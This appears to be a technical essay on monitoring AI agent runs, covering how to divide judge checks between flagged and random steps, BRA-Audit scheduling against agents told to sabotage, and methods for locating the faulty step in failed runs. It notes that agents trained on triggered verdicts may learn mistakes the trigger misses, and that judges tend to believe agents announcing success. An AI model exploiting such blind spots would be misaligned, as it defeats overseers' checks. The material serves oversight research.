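Agents are often overconfident. When Li, Duan and colleagues asked Gemma how confident it was, it gave the highest possible answer at 86% of steps, although it failed 31% of the AppWorld tasks. Oh and colleagues warn that stated confidence becomes more inflated as the record grows. In Mao and colleagues' study, Kimi wrote and ran its own tests in 440 of 500 runs, and 157 of those (36%) ended in a wrong fix. Its failure rate over all runs was 37%, so the runs it tested were barely more likely than average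 to be right.

Lowering the threshold can add many judge calls. If the trigger scores a mistake the same as a sound step, catching it requires a threshold so low that most sound steps go to the judge too. Combining signals can help when they miss different mistakes. For example, a rule that flags every edit to a test file would catch step 30 regardless of the agent's confidence.

The developer may also never find out about these mistakes, because the judge's record contains only the steps that the trigger flagged. Training on the judge's verdicts then penalizes the agent only for mistakes that set off the trigger, so the agent may learn to make mistakes that the trigger misses.

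The remedy is to reserve some of the judge's checks for randomly chosen steps that the trigger did not flag. These checks catch only a few of the confident mistakes, but they can be used to estimate how many there are.

### Estimating what the trigger misses

Suppose the judge checks every flagged step and finds *B* bad ones. It also checks *m* randomly drawn steps out of the *U* that the trigger did not flag, and finds *x* bad ones. Each of these represents *U*/*m* steps, as in inverse-probability weighting, so the estimated number of bad steps the trigger missed is *Ux*/*m*. The trigger's miss rate is then

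$$\frac{Ux/m}{B+Ux/m}$$

In an example with 100 runs of 100 steps each, the trigger flags 400 of the 10,000 steps, and the judge finds that 120 of them are bad. The judge also checks the reserve, which is 2% of the other 9,600 steps, and finds that three of those 192 steps are bad. At that rate, the trigger missed an estimated 150 of 270 bad steps, or 56%.

The same figures give an overall error rate of 2.7%, although 30% of the flagged steps were bad. A developer who used only the triggered checks to measure the agent would overestimate its error rate elevenfold. The trigger is still useful because a flagged step is 19 times as likely to be bad as an unflagged one. If the two rates were similar, random checks would work as well.

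Three mistakes are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. Even if steps were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 20% to 80%. With 960 checks and 15 mistakes found, it would narrow to between 41% and 67%. Finding no bad steps in a reserve of 192 checks is only weak reassurance, because the 95% upper limit on the share of bad steps among those the trigger passed is about 1.6%, which still allows for 150 missed mistakes.

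False alarms can also inflate this estimate, as they can any estimate of rare faults. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about two of the three apparent mistakes would be false alarms. A person should therefore check every step marked bad in the reserve, which takes little time because there are so few.

Mistakes that the judge overlooks are harder to correct for. If it overlooks the same share of bad steps among those the trigger flagged and those it didn't, the estimate of the trigger's miss rate is unaffected. But the judge may be more likely to overlook mistakes that the trigger also missed. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the bad steps that the trigger flagged and only 40% of those it didn't. The true miss rate in the example is then 71%, not 56%. To detect this, a person has to assess some of the reserve steps that the judge accepted.

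The developer also needs to keep the reserve running after the first estimate, because a new version of the agent may be more confident. The trigger will then fire less often, even if the agent makes just as many mistakes.

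## Dividing a fixed number of checks among the steps

When the number of checks is fixed, the developer has to decide how many to spend on each kind of step. The best division depends on the aim. A division that catches the most errors isn't the one that best measures how often they occur. (Checks for training raise a further question, because the verdicts then also have to say something about earlier steps.)

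In a hypothetical run of 200 steps, 20 are consequential, such as deleting files, sending payments or settling the overall plan, and the agent gets 20% of them wrong. The other 180 are routine, and it gets 1% of them wrong. The average run contains 5.8 errors, four of them in consequential steps. The developer can check only 40 steps, and for now the judge is always right. Choosing the 40 steps uniformly at random catches a fifth of the errors on average, or 1.16 per run.

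### Measuring the error rate

Most uniform draws land on routine steps, where the result is nearly always the same. To measure the error rate more precisely, the developer can split the steps into groups, draw at random within each group, and weight each group's error rate by its size. Suppose group *h* has $N_h$ steps, the judge checks $n_h$ of them, and the results within the group have standard deviation $S_h$. The variance of the estimated number of bad steps is

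$$\sum_h N_h^2 S_h^2\left(\frac{1}{n_h}-\frac{1}{N_h}\right)$$

One more check in a group lowers this sum by about $N_h^2S_h^2/n_h^2$. If the check costs $c_h$, the reduction per unit of cost is $N_h^2S_h^2/(c_h n_h^2)$. At the best division this figure is the same for every group, since otherwise the developer could gain by moving money from one group to another. Solving for $n_h$ gives

$$n_h \propto \frac{N_h S_h}{\sqrt{c_h}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{n_h}{N_h} \propto \frac{S_h}{\sqrt{c_h}}$$

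A step's chance of being checked should be proportional to the standard deviation of its result divided by the square root of the cost of checking it. This rule is called Neyman allocation. *TS-Neyman* (2026) applies the version in which every check costs the same to evaluating models on a limited budget.

For a result that is either good or bad, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), or 0.0995 for routine steps and 0.4 for consequential ones. If every check costs the same, the 40 checks divide in the ratio 17.9 to 8, or 28 routine steps and 12 consequential ones. The consequential steps are 20 times as likely to be wrong but only about four times as likely to be checked. If checking a consequential step cost four times as much as checking a routine one, the same budget would cover about 20 routine checks and five consequential ones.

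With Neyman allocation, the estimate of the run's overall error rate has a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for uniform draws. Uniform drawing would need about 65 checks to match that precision. The gain is often smaller when the groups differ less. In a design where people review some of a language model's ratings, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that dividing the reviews unequally saves at most 12.9%, even when the model predicts human ratings well in one group and badly in the other.

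The developer also has to know the standard deviations, which depend on the error rates the checks are meant to measure. A pilot can provide estimates. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) checks ten items from each group, estimates the standard deviations, and divides the remaining checks accordingly. In the example, a sample of ten routine steps has a 90% chance of containing no errors. A naive estimate of their standard deviation would then be zero, and they would get no more checks. To prevent this, the method adds half an error and half a success to each group's counts. If the pilot finds no errors in ten routine steps and two in ten consequential ones, the method assigns 18 of the other 20 checks to routine steps and two to consequential ones, so the final division is again 28 and 12.

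Pilots don't always work this well. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a proof by Cai and Rafi that a small pilot can be noisy enough to make Neyman allocation worse than giving every group the same number of checks. A cheap judge's scores can replace the pilot. If the judge puts the chance of an error at *s*, the estimated variance is *s*(1 − *s*). *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) tests this and finds that it can leave too few checks for a group whose results still vary a lot, so its method guarantees each group at least two.

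### Catching errors

For catching errors, variance is irrelevant. A check on a step is worth the chance that the step is wrong (*p*), times the harm the error would do (*h*), times the chance that the judge notices it (*r*). The developer should rank the steps by

$$\frac{p\,h\,r}{c}$$

and work down the list until the budget runs out. If harm, detection and cost are the same for every step, the 20 consequential steps come first and the other 20 checks go to routine steps.

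| Division of 40 checks | Routine steps checked | Consequential steps checked | Errors caught | Standard deviation, overall error rate | Standard deviation, routine error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 36 on average | 4 on average | 1.16 | 2.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Neyman | 28 | 12 | 2.7 | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Consequential first | 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 points | 2.1 points |

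Checking every consequential step catches over three times as many errors as drawing steps uniformly. It gives a poorer estimate of the routine error rate because it covers only one routine step in nine. The 20 checks on routine steps find no error in 82% of runs, and any error they do find counts as nine in the estimate. The loss is modest here, and the estimate of the overall error rate is still more precise than with uniform draws because the consequential steps add no sampling error. With a budget of only 20 checks, the same ranking would leave every routine step unchecked and give no estimate of their error rate.

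Even with 40 checks, the developer has to choose the 20 routine steps at random, because picking the most suspicious ones would bias the estimate. Each check moved from a consequential step to a routine one reduces the number of errors caught by 0.19 on average, so a developer can work out how many fewer errors they would catch in exchange for a better estimate.

The judge's chance of detecting an error can change which steps should be checked first. Suppose an error in a consequential step does ten times as much harm as one in a routine step, but checking the step costs four times as much. If the judge detects half of the consequential errors and 90% of the routine ones, the scores are 0.25 and 0.009, so the consequential steps still come first. If it detects only one in 50 consequential errors, perhaps because they are bad plans that read well, the score for those steps falls to 0.010.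 Checking them is then hardly better than checking routine steps, and the money might be better spent on a different kind of check.

A ranking can also point to the wrong steps. *ReplayAudit* (2026) audits training runs that one company carries out for another, by repeating selected training steps and comparing the results. With ten altered steps in a run of 100, uniform drawing needed 20 checks for a 90% chance of hitting at least one. Putting suspicious-looking steps into a separate group cut this to 6, because that group contained five of the ten. With five altered steps, the number fell from 37 to 12, because the group contained two of them. But when the fault was five skipped updates, the group contained none of them, and the number rose from 37 to 46. These numbers of checks were calculated with the altered steps already known, so an auditor could not have chosen them in advance.

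Letting the agent choose what to check is risky too. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tested agents that inherit notes from earlier work and can verify only two of them against the original records. It reports that the agents systematically neglected a constraint their decision depended on, and that reassigning one of the two checks to that constraint removed some of the resulting bad decisions.

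### BRA-Audit: following the dependencies

The harm an error does depends partly on how much later work builds on it. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this to place checks in systems where several agents work together and read one another's messages. It represents the run as a graph in which each message, tool result or other output is a point, with an arrow to every output that uses it.

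The weight of a point *u* is

$$w(u) = \text{rounds since its agent's last audit} \times (1 + \text{number of later points that depend on } u)$$

For each point *v*, the method then adds up the weights of *v* and of every earlier point that can reach it without passing through an audited point. This sum measures how much unchecked material *v* depends on. The goal is to minimise *J*, the total of these sums over all points.

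Before each round of work, the scheduler does the following:

1. It sets the budget as a share of the points it could audit, such as 40%.
2. It calculates how much auditing each candidate would reduce *J*, and picks the one with the largest reduction.
3. It recalculates the reductions, since the new audit makes some others less useful, and repeats until the budget is spent.
4. During the round, a judge reads everything between each chosen point and the audited points before it. If it finds a problem, the system blocks the output, undoes the affected work and runs it again.

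In the last round, the agent that produces the final result always gets an audit.

For example, suppose six messages form a chain and every agent had its last audit one round ago. The weights are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and *J* is 91. Auditing the third message removes a weight of 15 from each of the three messages after it, which reduces *J* by 45. Auditing the second would reduce *J* by 44 and auditing the first by only 30, so the third gets the first check. The second check goes to the first message and reduces *J* by another 12. If the fifth message's agent had gone five rounds without an audit, the second check would go to the fifth message instead.

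Wang, Lin and colleagues tested this with 20% of the agents instructed to sabotage the task. The table shows the results on 150 reasoning questions and on an open-ended task in which agents develop research ideas together. Without sabotage, the scores were 0.920 and 0.897.

| Share of points audited | Reasoning: score | Tokens | Research: score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | 6,800 | 0.377 | 29,100 |
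| 20% | 0.760 | 6,900 | 0.757 | 33,200 |
| 40%, placed at random | 0.820 | 8,000 | 0.821 | 37,400 |
| 40%, placed by BRA-Audit | 0.860 | 8,200 | 0.902 | 38,500 |
| 60% | 0.873 | 9,600 | 0.906 | 42,900 |
| 100% | 0.893 | 11,300 | 0.897 | 46,800 |

Auditing 40% of the points instead of all of them used 28% fewer tokens on the reasoning questions and scored 3.3 points lower. On the research task, it used 18% fewer tokens and scored about the same. More audits also raised the false-alarm rate on runs without sabotage, from 5–6% with 40% of points audited to 12–16% with all of them. But frequent audits caught problems earlier, so the system had less work to redo.

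The comparison with random placement isolates the effect of scheduling, which added 8.1 points on the research task and 4.0 on the reasoning questions, though the latter is only six of the 150 questions. Wang, Lin and colleagues also argue that a single audit at the end would have to cover a long, tangled record and would leave more work to undo. That is plausible, but they didn't test such an audit, so the size of the advantage over it is unknown.

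Both parts of the weight helped. On a third set of tasks, in which agents coordinate across a network, the score fell from 0.821 with the full weight to 0.758 without the time since the last audit and to 0.793 without the number of dependent points. The time since the last audit may have mattered so much because the same agents were saboteurs throughout, so checking each agent in turn was bound to find them. It would probably matter less if any agent could make an occasional mistake.

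The weight also covers only part of the ranking formula. The number of dependent points stands in for harm, and the time without an audit stands in for the chance of an error. The weight has no term for the judge's chance of noticing the error, and every audit counts the same towards the budget, whatever its length. The method also needs adapting for a single agent, which rereads its whole record at every step. Every later step then depends on every earlier one, so counting dependent points just favours early steps. A developer could instead count the later steps that use a particular file or result.

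### A few strong checks or many weak ones

The same budget can buy a few verdicts from an expensive judge or many from a cheap one. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) compared 27 judges on 1,019 computer-use runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. It also selected 284 hard cases, mostly runs on which the annotators had disagreed. A judge that always answered "failure" would be right on 70% of these hard cases, so the share of failures caught and the share of successes wrongly rejected are more informative than accuracy.

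| Judge | Cost for all 1,019 runs | Accuracy, all runs | Accuracy, hard cases | Hard cases: failures caught | Hard cases: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $86.04 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | $45.44 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $2.02 | 87.0% | 57.0% | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 86.1% | 60.2% | 57.6% | 33.7% |

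OS-Shepherd-9B is a small open model that Sun and colleagues trained to judge agent runs. One verdict from Claude Opus 4.8 costs as much as 63 from OS-Shepherd, and per dollar the small model catches about 52 times as many failures, even on hard cases. If many runs would otherwise go unchecked, using OS-Shepherd on all of them catches more failures than using Opus on a few. This advantage ends once OS-Shepherd has read everything, because more money can then only buy second opinions, and a stronger judge is likely to give better ones.

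Some judges are too weak to help, no matter how many calls they get. Qwen3-VL-30B caught 46% of all failed runs but only 1.5% of the hard ones. These figures are for whole runs and may not hold for single steps.

Repeating a weak check adds little, because the repeats mostly make the same mistakes. OS-Shepherd misses 42% of the hard failures. If its misses were independent, three readings would all miss the same failure only 8% of the time, although acting on any one alarm would also reject 71% of the successful hard runs. But when Sun and colleagues ran the same judge again with some randomness, only 6–9% of its verdicts changed. Using different judges didn't help much either, because they tended to fail on the same runs. A vote among the top three was about one point more accurate than the best judge alone and cost several times as much. At least one of the judges was right in 99% of runs,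 but there was no way to tell from the vote which one it was.

The design effect for steps from the same run also applies to judges. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ*, the judges are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and at that correlation even a larger panel could not exceed 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel was 0.2 points more accurate than its best member on one dataset and 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on two others.

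Unanimous agreement among judges is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the judges were independent. When Kohli's judges all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly estimates that ten open-weight judges provide only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree.

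Repeating a check helps against random noise in a single judge's answers, but not when the judges share a bias, such as the tendency to believe an agent that announces success, which Sun and colleagues found. *VStress* (2026) concludes that another check is worth running only if it adds information the earlier ones lacked. Running the tests or querying the database is more likely to do so than asking a second model to read the same log.

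### Cheap scores on every step, costly checks on some

For measuring an error rate, the developer can use both kinds of judge. A costly judge can correct a cheap scorer on a random sample of steps, just as a person can correct a judge. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show how to choose that sample. Their estimate of the error rate over *T* steps is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t + (y_t - f_t)\,\frac{\xi_t}{\pi_t}\right]$$

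Here *f*ₜ is the cheap scorer's score for step *t*, *y*ₜ is the costly judge's verdict (1 for a bad step), *π*ₜ is the chance of drawing the step, and *ξ*ₜ is 1 if it is drawn and 0 otherwise. Suppose the scorer gives a sound step 0.9 and the chance of drawing it is 25%. The step adds 0.9 to the sum if it is not drawn, and 0.9 − 0.9/0.25, or −2.7, if it is. The average is zero, the correct value for a sound step. The estimate is therefore unbiased however poor the scorer is, provided the judge is right.

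To minimise the variance, *π*ₜ should be proportional to the typical size of the scorer's error on that kind of step:

$$\pi_t \propto \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(y_t-f_t)^2\right]}$$

This is Neyman allocation with the scorer's error in place of the standard deviation of the result. If the scorer reliably recognises a certain kind of bad step, the costly judge needs to check very few of those steps to measure the error rate. Someone who wants to fix errors, however, would check those steps first.

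Zrnic and Candès tested the method on survey data, where each respondent's score was a model's prediction of whether they approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. For the same precision, the method needed over 85% fewer answers than an ordinary random sample. Most of that reduction came from using predictions. Compared with a random sample that also used the predictions, choosing whom to ask reduced the number of answers needed by about 25% on this survey and by over 60% on census data.

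A confident mistake by the scorer can ruin the estimate, because a bad step with only a 0.5% chance of being drawn counts as about 200 bad steps if it is drawn. Zrnic and Candès mix the rule with uniform sampling so that no step's chance gets close to zero. Even so, with a model trained on only ten examples, their method did worse than uniform sampling until they retrained the model on the new answers. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the same weakness by learning a smoother sampling rule from the uncertainty scores.

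How many steps should the costly judge see? Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the answer from the two prices. If every step has the same chance of being drawn, the best rate is

$$\pi = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{cheap}}}{c_{\text{costly}}}\cdot\frac{M}{V-M}}$$

where *V* is the variance of the costly verdicts and *M* is the cheap scorer's mean squared error. If the scorer accounts for half the variance, so that *M* = *V*/2, the second fraction is 1. A judge that costs 100 times as much as the scorer should then see one step in ten, and one that costs 400 times as much should see one in 20.

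The formula also shows when to drop the cheap scorer. As *M* approaches *V*, the rate reaches 100%, and the cheap scorer only adds work. *M* can easily get that high when errors are rare. In the 200-step run, 2.9% of steps are bad and *V* is 0.028. A scorer that answers only yes or no and is wrong on 5% of steps has an *M* of 0.05, so using it is worse than having no scorer until the developer converts its answers into calibrated probabilities.

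Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their rules on comparisons between two chatbots' answers. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, gave the cheap scores, and the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash was the costly label. The version of the rules that also varied the rate of costly labels with the scorer's uncertainty needed about 40% of the budget required by costly labels alone to estimate how often one chatbot won, with a typical error of five percentage points.

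That version was only slightly better than a fixed rate on the ordinary datasets, because the scorer's stated uncertainty varied little and was often wrong. It did clearly better on a set of only the easiest and hardest comparisons. The researchers had taken the settings for these tests from comparisons between other chatbots, and the gains were smaller when they estimated the settings from 200 fully labelled examples. For a new agent with no labelled runs, a fixed random rate is a sensible starting point, and the developer can vary it once there are enough costly verdicts to show where the cheap scorer goes wrong.

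## Finding the faulty step after a check fails

When a check on a segment fails, the developer knows that something in the segment went wrong, but not at which step. They can go back to the last saved state without knowing the step, but they have to find it to fix the agent, give it specific advice or label its mistakes for training. Finding it takes further checks.

The judge can read the whole segment once and name the faulty step. It can also start at the beginning, read one more step at a time and stop at the first error. Or it can check the middle of the segment, discard the half without the fault and repeat. Programmers use this last method, called binary search, to find which change broke a program.

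### The arithmetic of halving

Suppose the state before step 1 was sound and a check after step 128 fails. The judge examines the state after step 64. If that state is faulty, the fault lies in steps 1 to 64, and otherwise in steps 65 to 128. Each check halves the number of candidates, so the number of checks for *n* steps is

$$q = \lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

For 128 steps, this is 7. Going step by step would take about 64 checks on average if the fault could be anywhere.

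Halving takes few calls but can still involve a lot of reading. A judge that has to read the steps, instead of testing a saved state, reads 128 steps, then 64, and so on down to 2. The total is 254 steps, almost twice as many as reading the segment once. Going step by step and rereading the history each time requires far more reading, 2,080 steps for a fault at step 64. Halving is therefore most useful when most of the time or money spent on a check goes to running tests on a state or paying a person to inspect it.

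A single wrong verdict also makes halving fail, because all the remaining checks then fall in the wrong half. If each verdict is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all seven are right only 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the time. A majority vote of three independent checks is right 97.2% of the time, which raises the chance that all seven verdicts are right to 82%. This takes 21 checks, or about 15 if the judge makes the third check only when the first two disagree. But repeated checks by the same judge tend to repeat its mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller.

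The answer depends on two verdicts, that the state before the named step is sound and that the state after it is faulty. Rechecking only these two may take less work. Suppose the fault is at step 20, but the judge wrongly accepts the state after step 64. It then finds every later state faulty and names step 65. Rechecking the state after step 64 has a good chance of exposing the mistake.

### Errors that disappear

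Halving relies on a run staying wrong once it has gone wrong. Suppose that in the calendar run the agent overwrites a settings file by accident at step 3 and restores it at step 9. At step 14 it edits the wrong function, as before, and a check after step 16 fails. The judge examines the state after step 8, finds the damaged file and rules out steps 9 to 16. It then finds the state faulty after step 4, sound after step 2 and faulty after step 3, so it names step 3. All four verdicts are correct, but the check failed because of the edit at step 14.

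A harmless mistake can also mislead the search for the faulty step if the judge checks a half for any mistake at all. *TRAJDEBUG* gives the example of an agent that counts four search results as two but never uses the number. The search may end at that miscount instead of the step that caused the failure.

Such errors are common. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, an average of more than seven per run. Each run had one critical error. The agent later repaired 61.9% of the others, and another 6.6% stayed in place without affecting anything. Only 31.4% persisted to the end.

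Rerunning the failed test is safer than asking a general question about mistakes, because an unrelated mistake usually won't change the test's result. But the test must have passed at the start of the segment. A test for the bug that the agent is supposed to fix fails from the beginning, so it can't show where the agent went wrong.

### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) compares the three methods on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer questions using web browsers and other tools. An algorithm designed the teams in 126 of the runs, which have at most 10 steps each. The other 58 runs come from a hand-built system and have up to 130 steps.

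The judge had to find the decisive error, the one whose correction would have led to success if the rest of the run had gone well. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts:

$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\}$$

Here *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, *τ* is the original run, and *τ*⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run with step *t* corrected.

Under this definition, the earliest decisive error is the first mistake, even a harmless one, because correcting it leads to success if every later action is right. In practice, three experts read the records and used their judgment, which took 84 hours. Under their guidelines, they were to pick the agent that made the most serious mistake and then find the step where it occurred.

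*ReplayRCA* (2026) actually runs this thought experiment. It restores the environment to the state before the suspected step, takes a different action and lets the same agent continue. As a control, it also repeats the original action and lets the agent continue, since a fresh attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. The method requires an environment that it can restore exactly.

The table shows results on Who&When with GPT-4o as the judge. Accuracy at identifying the exact step is the average of tests in which the judge was given the correct answer and tests in which it wasn't.

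| Method | Exact step, short runs | Exact step, long runs | Within five steps, long runs | Tokens per long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% | not reported | none |
| Whole run at once | 13.0% | 4.4% | 43.1% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 20.4% | 7.9% | 33.6% | 87,720 |
| Halving | 20.3% | 6.9% | 36.2% | 34,659 |

No method was much better than guessing at finding the exact step. The best and worst methods on long runs differed by only about two of the 58 runs, which is weak evidence that one is better. Reading the whole run worked best for getting close to the faulty step. Halving used twice as many tokens as a single reading, as expected from the arithmetic. It was also at a disadvantage because its prompt asked for a verdict without any reasoning. The other two methods did worse when Zhang and colleagues stopped asking them for reasoning.

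### Newer judges and longer runs

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with stronger judges on 1,243 failed web-research runs, which averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens. Annotators marked the critical step and a range of neighbouring steps that were equally defensible answers. The results below are for GPT-5.5, with costs measured on a sample of 100 runs.

| Method | Exact step | Within the accepted range | Judge calls | Input tokens |
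|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once | 38.3% | 51.9% | 1.0 | 68,900 |
| Step by step | 31.3% | 45.5% | 18.7 | 858,800 |
| Halving | 39.0% | 51.3% | 5.2 | 203,300 |
| SearchAuditor | 44.9% | 58.7% | 5.1 | 275,600 |

Halving was no better than a single reading and used three times as many tokens. Going step by step was the least accurate and used the most tokens. That method stops at the first step that looks decisive, so one false alarm can end the search too early. The three basic methods ranked almost the same with Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

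SearchAuditor reads the run in three ways: as a whole, backwards from requirements that the answer doesn't meet, and forwards against a plan. A further model call examines the evidence around each proposed step and decides which step is faulty. On a subset of 300 runs, Liang and colleagues replaced this call with a vote, and accuracy in identifying the exact step fell from 49.0% to 44.3%.

They also tested whether a diagnosis helps the agent. They resumed 213 failed runs by the model Kimi-K2.6 from the step that SearchAuditor had identified and added its advice. This fixed 17.4% of the runs, compared with 9.4% when the agent started over. Resuming from the same step with only a general hint to reconsider fixed 5.6%, so resuming there worked better than starting over only when the agent was also told what to change.

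Halving seems especially sensitive to the choice of judge. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on several datasets without giving the judge the correct answers. On CORRECT-Error, halving found the exact faulty step in 9.7% of runs with GPT-4o as the judge and 59.9% with the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the short Who&When runs, GPT-4o did better, with 22.2% to Qwen's 2.7%. A model that tends to answer "first half" would do well on datasets where faults come early, which may explain some of these differences.

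SOAP is designed for cases where the consequences of a mistake look worse than the mistake itself, such as a wrong click followed by several failed attempts to recover. It runs the transcript through an open model without asking it for a verdict, and gives a high score to steps whose internal representations in the model fit poorly with patterns found in other failed runs. It then uses the model's attention, which indicates what earlier text each step draws on, to pass some of each score back to earlier steps.

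With Qwen, SOAP found the exact faulty step in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs and 34.5% of the long ones. The best prompting method with the same model reached 39.7% and 21.8%. There were only 29 long runs, so the difference there is about four runs. SOAP needs no labelled steps for its reference patterns, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels on a fifth of the runs to choose its settings.

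*TRAJDEBUG* lists the mistakes at each step, groups related ones, and determines whether the agent repaired them and whether they left lasting damage. A model then chooses the critical step, mainly from the errors that still mattered at the end. On 86 failed coding runs averaging 120 steps, this method found the exact step in 24.4%, compared with 17.4% for the best of seven models reading each run in a single pass. When the method skipped the sorting of errors, its accuracy fell to 16.3%.

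Another approach is to make the judge keep searching. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools for searching a run's files, then told them three more times to challenge their diagnosis and read new evidence. On 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's score for classifying the root cause from 0.471 to 0.608. Asking it only to reconsider gave 0.479. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.356 to 0.569 with either instruction.

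Extra passes help only when the judge hasn't yet read the whole run. On the short Who&When runs, they lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.516 to 0.437, probably because the judge had already read everything and the prompts only pushed it to change its answer. Voting didn't help on long runs. On a set of 148, a majority vote of four separate attempts by Opus scored 0.430, below the 0.482 of a single attempt. The vote also cost almost twice as much as the repeated search, which scored 0.543.

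On the longer runs in these studies, the best methods identify the exact faulty step in roughly a quarter to a half of cases. That is accurate enough to help a developer decide where to look first, but not to justify undoing or penalising a step without other evidence.

### Is there a single decisive step?

Accuracy may be low partly because the question of which step was at fault has no single answer. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The paper attributes this to different views of how the agents should have worked. For example, one expert might expect a web search first, while another would accept starting with code. Some of the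 steps marked by only one expert may also reflect oversights by the others, since the experts didn't discuss their answers.

Other benchmarks don't show all of this disagreement. Liang and colleagues left out runs with several equally important errors, and only one person labelled each remaining run. Three annotators labelled 110 coding runs for *TRAJDEBUG*, which excludes the 24 runs where no two of them chose the same step. Pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time on the other 86 runs, which works out to about 52% across all 110.

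But disagreement among the annotators doesn't fully explain the judges' low scores. Going by those figures, an individual annotator matched the majority's choice on about 83% of the 86 runs, compared with 24.4% for the best automated method. The annotators did have extra help, including details of the failed tests and suggestions from three models, and each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority.

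In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the decisive step by experiment instead of relying on anyone's opinion. They restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 failed runs and measured how its chance of success changed. In 17 runs, one step accounted for at least half of the total drop. In the other 30, the drop was spread over several steps.

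Judges' answers matched these measurements poorly. Four OpenAI models named 162 steps as faulty, but the measured chance of success did not fall at 66% of them. Many of these estimates used only 16 restarts on each side of the step, so they could easily miss a drop of 0.1. The exact step with the largest drop is also hard to find. In simulations, even about 276 restarts per run located it only 28% of the time.

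The two newest judges also named a faulty step in eight of ten successful runs. If the failed check was a false alarm, judges like these will probably name a faulty step anyway, so the check is worth repeating before the search begins.

Halving works better for finding the point at which the agent can no longer succeed, because once the chance of success is zero, it stays zero. Searching 128 steps would take at most 168 restarts, with 24 at each of seven midpoints. In all 47 runs, Shen and colleagues found a point after which they could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 15%. That point came a median of six steps after the largest drop in the chance of success, so the developer would still have to search the preceding steps for the cause.

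## What a distant verdict can reveal about earlier steps

Finding the faulty step takes extra checks, and a developer who trains an agent on thousands of runs can rarely run them for every failure. The developer can instead estimate the value of individual steps from later verdicts. How well this works depends on how long after the step the verdict comes, what else the learner can see, and whether the verdict is a number or only a pass or fail.

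### A correct total with the wrong split

Suppose five steps raise an agent's chance of eventual success from 0.4 to 0.6. The agent finds the right file (+0.3), edits the wrong function in it (−0.2), undoes part of the edit (+0.1), and reads two files that make no difference. A judge that estimates the chance of success perfectly before the first step and after the last can recover the total change of 0.2, but not how much each step contributed. If the developer divides the total equally among the steps, each gets +0.04, including the bad edit.

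An extra check inside the segment may or may not help.

| Step | Actual change | Checks at both ends only | Extra check after step 2 | Extra check after step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.30 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.30 |
| 2 | −0.20 | +0.04 | +0.05 | −0.025 |
| 3 | +0.10 | +0.04 | +0.033 | −0.025 |
| 4 | 0 | +0.04 | +0.033 | −0.025 |
| 5 | 0 | +0.04 | +0.033 | −0.025 |

A check after step 2 still gives the bad edit credit, because the edit has cancelled most of the earlier gain but not all of it. That check reduces the total squared error of the five shares by less than 1%. A check after step 1 reduces it by 64%, although step 3 is then blamed for a repair.

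The changes between checkpoints always add up to the change over the whole run, because the values in between cancel, just as they do for single steps. They cancel even if the judge gets them wrong, so a correct total is no evidence that the judge split it correctly among the steps. For example, if the judge overestimates the value after step 1 by 0.1, step 1 gets 0.1 too much, the other four steps together get 0.1 too little, and the total is still 0.2.

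Real estimates are also noisy. If the developer estimates each value from ten restarts, the estimated change over the segment has a standard deviation of 0.22, which is larger than the change itself. With 100 restarts, the standard deviation is 0.07.

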